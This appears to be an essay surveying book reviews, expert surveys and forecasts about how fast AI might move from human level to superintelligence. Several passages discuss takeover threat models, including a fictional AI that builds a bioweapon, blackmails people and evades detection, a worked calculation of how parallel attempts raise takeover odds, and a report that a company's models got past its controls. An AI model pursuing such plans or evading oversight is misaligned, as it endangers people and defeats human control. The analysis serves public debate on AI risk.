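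Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published *Human Compatible* in 2019. Dihal (2020) reviewed it for *Physics Today* in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* She mentions when superintelligence might arrive, but not how fast a takeoff would be. Russell had told a private meeting that it might arrive within his children's lifetime, and less than two hours later a newspaper printed the remark with pictures of Terminator robots. Dihal's main objection is that too many people write about superintelligence and too few about problems such as algorithmic injustice. This objection is about priorities, and if superintelligence is unlikely or far off, it holds however fast a takeoff would be.

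Apart from Collier's, the review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that deals most directly with speed is Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). He considers a sharp jump in ability "far from certain". Others barely discuss speed. The reviewer for the AI news site Transformer, whose *Book Review* has the same title as Alexander's, says only that an immediate halt may be sensible if superintelligence could arrive without a warning shot. In The Spectator Australia's *The end is nigh* (2025), the reviewer agrees that AI has developed faster than people expected, but doesn't say how long a takeoff would last.

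Mark Huntington, a doctor who reviewed the book for *Family Medicine* in 2026, accepts its argument without discussing how long a takeoff would last. He points out that Yudkowsky and Soares predict the end point but not the route. A reader can therefore be persuaded of the danger without forming a view about speed.

*The AGI Chronicles* (October 2026), by *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, is a history of the race to build superintelligence. KLCC's *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds* (2026) introduces the book through the rivalries between the people involved. The New Republic's summary of its review, *Is the Superintelligence Debate Over?* (Bacharach, 2026), describes Roose as arguing that machines will "soon surpass us", a claim about the timeline, and adds that the future is not set.

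Bacharach begins with his own experience of using a cheap version of ChatGPT to list the book's many characters. He thinks the skeptics who call such tools useless are wrong, but that the public is right to distrust the industry. Both opinions are compatible with a takeoff of any length.

### The missing step

The complaint most relevant to speed is that the books don't explain how present AI would lead to superintelligence. The Spectator Australia's reviewer accepts that a much more advanced AI could easily kill everyone, at least as the book describes it, but says Yudkowsky and Soares skip the steps leading to one.

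That is a little unfair, because they do give reasons to expect one. But only one of the reasons Kraus lists, that AI could take over AI research, concerns speed, and it doesn't include a duration.

Readers made the same complaint about Bostrom. Sayuj noticed that all of Bostrom's routes begin when AI already exists. Joseph objected to Bostrom's formula for the speed of takeoff. He argued that nobody could define optimization power or recalcitrance for a system nobody knew how to build, so the symbols added only "a veneer of formalism". He was largely right, and researchers have since replaced both terms with quantities they can at least estimate.

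Clegg objected more specifically that great intelligence might not bring the ability to design computers. He suspected that none of the million most intelligent people on Earth could design a very powerful computer down to its components. This is a weak argument about a superintelligence, which would exceed the best chip designers along with nearly everyone else. It is a stronger argument about the start of a takeoff, when an AI that matches people in most respects might still be poor at AI research. Companies have since trained their models heavily on programming and research tasks, which makes this gap less likely.

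Kraus asks why Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clean break between AIs that are safe to study and the first one that could defeat everyone. He suggests they may be thinking of the step from chimpanzees to humans. They reply online that an AI people can safely test is "operating under a different regime". This is the same point as Yudkowsky's dragon, and it doesn't settle whether there would be a jump.

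Kraus also found it seriously implausible that, in the Sable story, the rest of the world has not adapted to AI capable enough to solve the Riemann hypothesis. Sable's developer does no real safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt it uncritically, there are no meaningful regulations, and intelligence agencies blame human hackers for its attacks.

Less than a year later, Alpöge and Anthropic's models proved the hypothesis, so Kraus's objection can be checked against events up to then. The world had changed as he expected, with a European law on AI and outside safety reviews, but OpenAI's models had still got past the company's controls. His objection is a good criticism of the story's setting, but a weaker reason to think that better-prepared companies would be safe.

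### Forecasts that failed

Some reviewers look at the authors' past predictions instead of their arguments. The Guardian cited a nanotechnology forecast that Yudkowsky had once dated to 2010 and that didn't come true. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that didn't happen either.

These failures matter when readers have to take an author's word. Arc reports that Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5 percent and Soares puts them above 95 percent. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once gave Roose the same 99.5 percent as the chance that AI would kill him. The book doesn't calculate any such number, so it rests largely on the judgment of the person who gives it, and a poor record is a good reason to trust that judgment less.

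But a wrong date is weak evidence about the length of a takeoff. Someone could predict human-level AI thirty years too early and still be right that superintelligence would follow within a year. Yudkowsky and Soares now avoid this problem by making a conditional claim, which a missed date can't refute.

Jeffrey Ladish, another commentator on AI risk, makes a version of the objection that concerns speed. Mowshowitz's blog roundup, *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Ladish as saying that AI was supposed to pass quickly from village idiot to Einstein and that this has "turned out to be quite wrong". Ladish thinks people might therefore be able to use AIs that aren't yet strongly superhuman to make later ones safer. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that this extra time is a major source of hope. He still considers the original claim more right than wrong, because he expects AI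 to spend years in that range, not decades.

Both readings of the record are reasonable, since chess took half a century and mathematics about five years. But Ladish has identified a prediction about speed that evidence can count against, and a missed date for nanotechnology can't test such a prediction.

Reviewers who hold failed forecasts against Yudkowsky should also count those of experts who expect slower progress. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AI experts predicted the length of software tasks, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported just over three hours for Anthropic's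 Mythos model. AI had made most of the progress predicted for the year in less than three weeks, though this is only one benchmark and one model.

### Motives, stories and style

Bacharach describes AI executives as greedy and "by turns messianic and apocalyptic". Some experts share his suspicion. In a 2026 survey of national security practitioners, one respondent accused companies of manipulating the definitions of human-level AI and superintelligence to attract investment.

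Such motives are a good reason to check what companies say, especially when only they hold the evidence, as with the data that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. But they don't prove that a claim about speed is false. They also fit some authors much better than others. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the industry's main project, so they have little reason to promote its products. Joseph suspected a different motive in Bostrom, whose last two chapters struck him as an advertisement for Yudkowsky's institute.

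Skeptics and people who expect fast AI progress both have reasons to misjudge its speed, so readers can't tell from motives which side is wrong. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), researchers said that companies exaggerate for their investors. One interviewee also said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

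Another objection comes from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who treats the Sable story as a forecast. In a review that Mowshowitz quotes, Marcus complains that Yudkowsky and Soares string together improbable events. The AI has to build a biological weapon, blackmail everyone in its way and avoid detection, and Marcus thinks all of this is very unlikely to happen together. Mowshowitz replies that the AI in the story tries many plans at once and expects some to fail.

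A takeover is much more likely if an AI has several ways to do each step than if it has only one. Suppose a takeover needs five steps, and each attempt at a step has an even chance of success. An AI that gets one try at each step succeeds about 3 percent of the time. If it has three independent ways to do each step, it succeeds about 51 percent of the time. Marcus is right that any one detailed story is very unlikely, but the chance of a takeover is the total over all the ways it might happen. His objection is about how a capable AI would gain power, so it would be the same if AI had taken fifty years to become that capable.

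Reviewers mention style more often than any of these points, though it has the least to do with speed. Transformer's reviewer considers it the bigger problem with the book and calls the prose "unbearably smug". The Spectator Australia's reviewer writes of "third-rate sci-fi". Some readers evidently judge the writing separately from the argument. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument, wishes Yudkowsky and Soares had hired a better editor but agrees that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone. The journalist Timothy Lee rejects the book's central arguments but thought it surprisingly well written.

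A commenter defending the book asked Transformer's reviewer if they disagreed with any of its arguments, and pointed out that the online resources cover much of what doesn't fit into 233 pages. That is a fair reply to complaints about parables and long sentences, but it answers Piper less fully. Piper thinks the book leaves some of its premises unstated, and readers can't judge a premise they haven't noticed.

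The writer Aella, also quoted by Mowshowitz, compares the critics to scientists who respond to a book about an approaching asteroid by complaining that it is 20 percent slower than the book says. The comparison holds for small corrections, since a takeoff of six days would leave people as helpless as one of five. But the critics' timelines differ from those in the fastest scenarios by factors of a hundred or more, enough to change how people could respond.

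### How long experts expect a takeoff to last

Surveys address the length of a takeoff more directly than most reviewers do. The newest is *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues asked 111 American national security practitioners, between April 30 and July 15, 2026, when AI would have human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and when it would significantly surpass humans in all of them. The median answers were 2032 and 2038. The median gap between a respondent's two dates was five years, which needn't match the six years between the median dates.

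Twenty people said that AI would never advance from human level to superintelligence, while 81 percent expected it to do so within ten years. The 81 percent probably covers only people who gave a date, because if it covered all 111, the twenty would make up 18 percent and hardly anyone would be left to expect a longer gap. If it does cover only those people, about 74 of the 111, or two-thirds, expected a gap of ten years or less. The median gap of five years would also be longer if it counted the twenty as later than everyone else.

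The sample is also unusual because most respondents had worked in government, and 93 percent had already dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy. The institute sent 350 invitations through professional networks, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that people who consider AI important may be overrepresented. Their survey also had support from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that Tegmark helped to found. So the survey shows what some of the people who would have to respond to a takeoff expect, but it doesn't measure what AI researchers think.

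*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, posted online in 2025, reports a survey of AI researchers that Vincent Müller and Bostrom carried out in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that human-level AI existed, then estimate how likely it was to be followed by a machine that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The median estimate was 10 percent within two years and 75 percent within thirty.

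Müller and Bostrom conclude that experts give a fast takeoff a low probability. But Bostrom's own book classifies a two-year takeoff as moderate. The 10 percent that experts gave to a takeoff within two years includes those lasting only minutes, so the probability of one lasting days must be even lower. The survey also can't distinguish people who expect a takeoff to last three years from people who expect 25.

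The median answer for thirty years was 90 percent among participants at a conference on general AI and 50 percent among the hundred most-cited AI researchers.

Volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus have for years answered a similar question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, written by a user named casens, about when the first superintelligent AI will follow. In November 2024, the median of 283 forecasters was 42.2 months, with about a tenth of the probability on more than fifty years. By late October 2025, the median had fallen to 32.8 months. In a companion question with nearly the same title, Barnett (2020) asked about an "oracle", an AI that answers questions, and the median was 22.4 months.

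| Who answered | When | Starting point | Expected time to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and conference participants | 2012–13 | Human-level AI | 10% chance within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| Metaculus volunteers | November 2024 | Weakly general AI | Median 42.2 months |
| Metaculus volunteers | October 2025 | Weakly general AI | Median 32.8 months |
| US national security practitioners | April–July 2026 | Human-level AI in all domains | Median 5 years; 20 people said never |

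Metaculus users estimate the time to superintelligence from a weaker AI than the other surveys use, and their answers don't fit together well. In July 2026, they forecast the first weakly general AI for September 2027 and the first general AI for November 2030. If superintelligence came 32.8 months after the weaker system, it would arrive in May 2030, about five months before general AI. Different people answer each question and medians don't simply add up, but the mismatch is still a reason not to take the 32.8 months too literally. Shlegeris declined to answer this question himself because he worried that the answer might depend on "finicky details".

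Wording can greatly change survey answers. AI Impacts defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and full automation of labor as AI that can do the same for every occupation. The two sound almost alike, since an occupation is a collection of tasks. But in 2023, more than two thousand AI researchers gave the first an even chance by 2047 and the second an even chance by 2116. That 69-year gap, caused partly by wording, is far longer than the takeoffs these surveys are meant to measure.

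None of the questions covers a takeoff of days, so the share of experts who expect one is unknown. The median of several years suggests that most respondents don't expect one.

Interviews reveal reasons better than surveys do. Field and colleagues invited 182 AI researchers in August and September 2025 and interviewed the 25 who agreed. Sixteen expressed doubts about explosive growth, most often because of limits on computing power or data. But only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

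Twenty of the 25 also named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so at least eleven people were worried about automation even though they doubted an explosion. Seventeen of the researchers feared that AI would develop faster than people could adapt, which could happen even with steady growth. The sample is small and not random, and one person sorted the answers into themes.

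### Whether opinions moved in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026 how much AI would change society by 2040, but didn't ask about takeoff. Participants answered on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average for superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Most stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

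On Metaculus, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved by only 24 days between October 2025 and July 2026. But the range covering the middle half of the forecast narrowed from about five years to about three, so forecasters became more confident about nearly the same date. Several of the national security practitioners said their own timelines had shortened in recent months.

A difference in who is answering can look like a change in opinion. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports that 59 people at a private summit in February 2026 gave a median of 2033 for AI that could do more than 90 percent of jobs. Two to three months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, assuming it arrives this century. The 17-year gap reflects the different groups surveyed, not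 a shift in expert opinion over that time. The definitions don't explain it, because the safety leaders' definition included physical jobs, which several of them said had pushed their dates later. Commenters under the survey pointed out that the organizers had invited people who were already worried about AI and largely shared one outlook.

Averages also hide how unsure individuals are. One commenter noted that in January 2026, Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, had an 80 percent range of 2027 to 2195 for when superintelligence would arrive.

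The public conversation changed more than these numbers did. The idea of an intelligence explosion became much more prominent, but it did not win general acceptance. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith reports that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is now about recursive self-improvement and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. He increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion. In September he had published a guest essay by Ramez Naam, who argued that no explosion was imminent. Three days after Smith's article, the psychologist Steven Pinker published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), a long essay on the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

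The surveys ended too early to show how events in the second half of the year affected expectations. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), Tkeshelashvili says that the national security survey opened just after Anthropic announced Mythos and closed just before the Hugging Face break-in became known. Its respondents were evenly divided on whether reliable warning signs would come before human-level AI, with 39 percent confident and 39 percent skeptical. They answered before OpenAI's two pauses and the mathematics results of the autumn. The institute would have to ask the same 111 people the same questions again to find out whether those events changed anyone's mind about takeoff.
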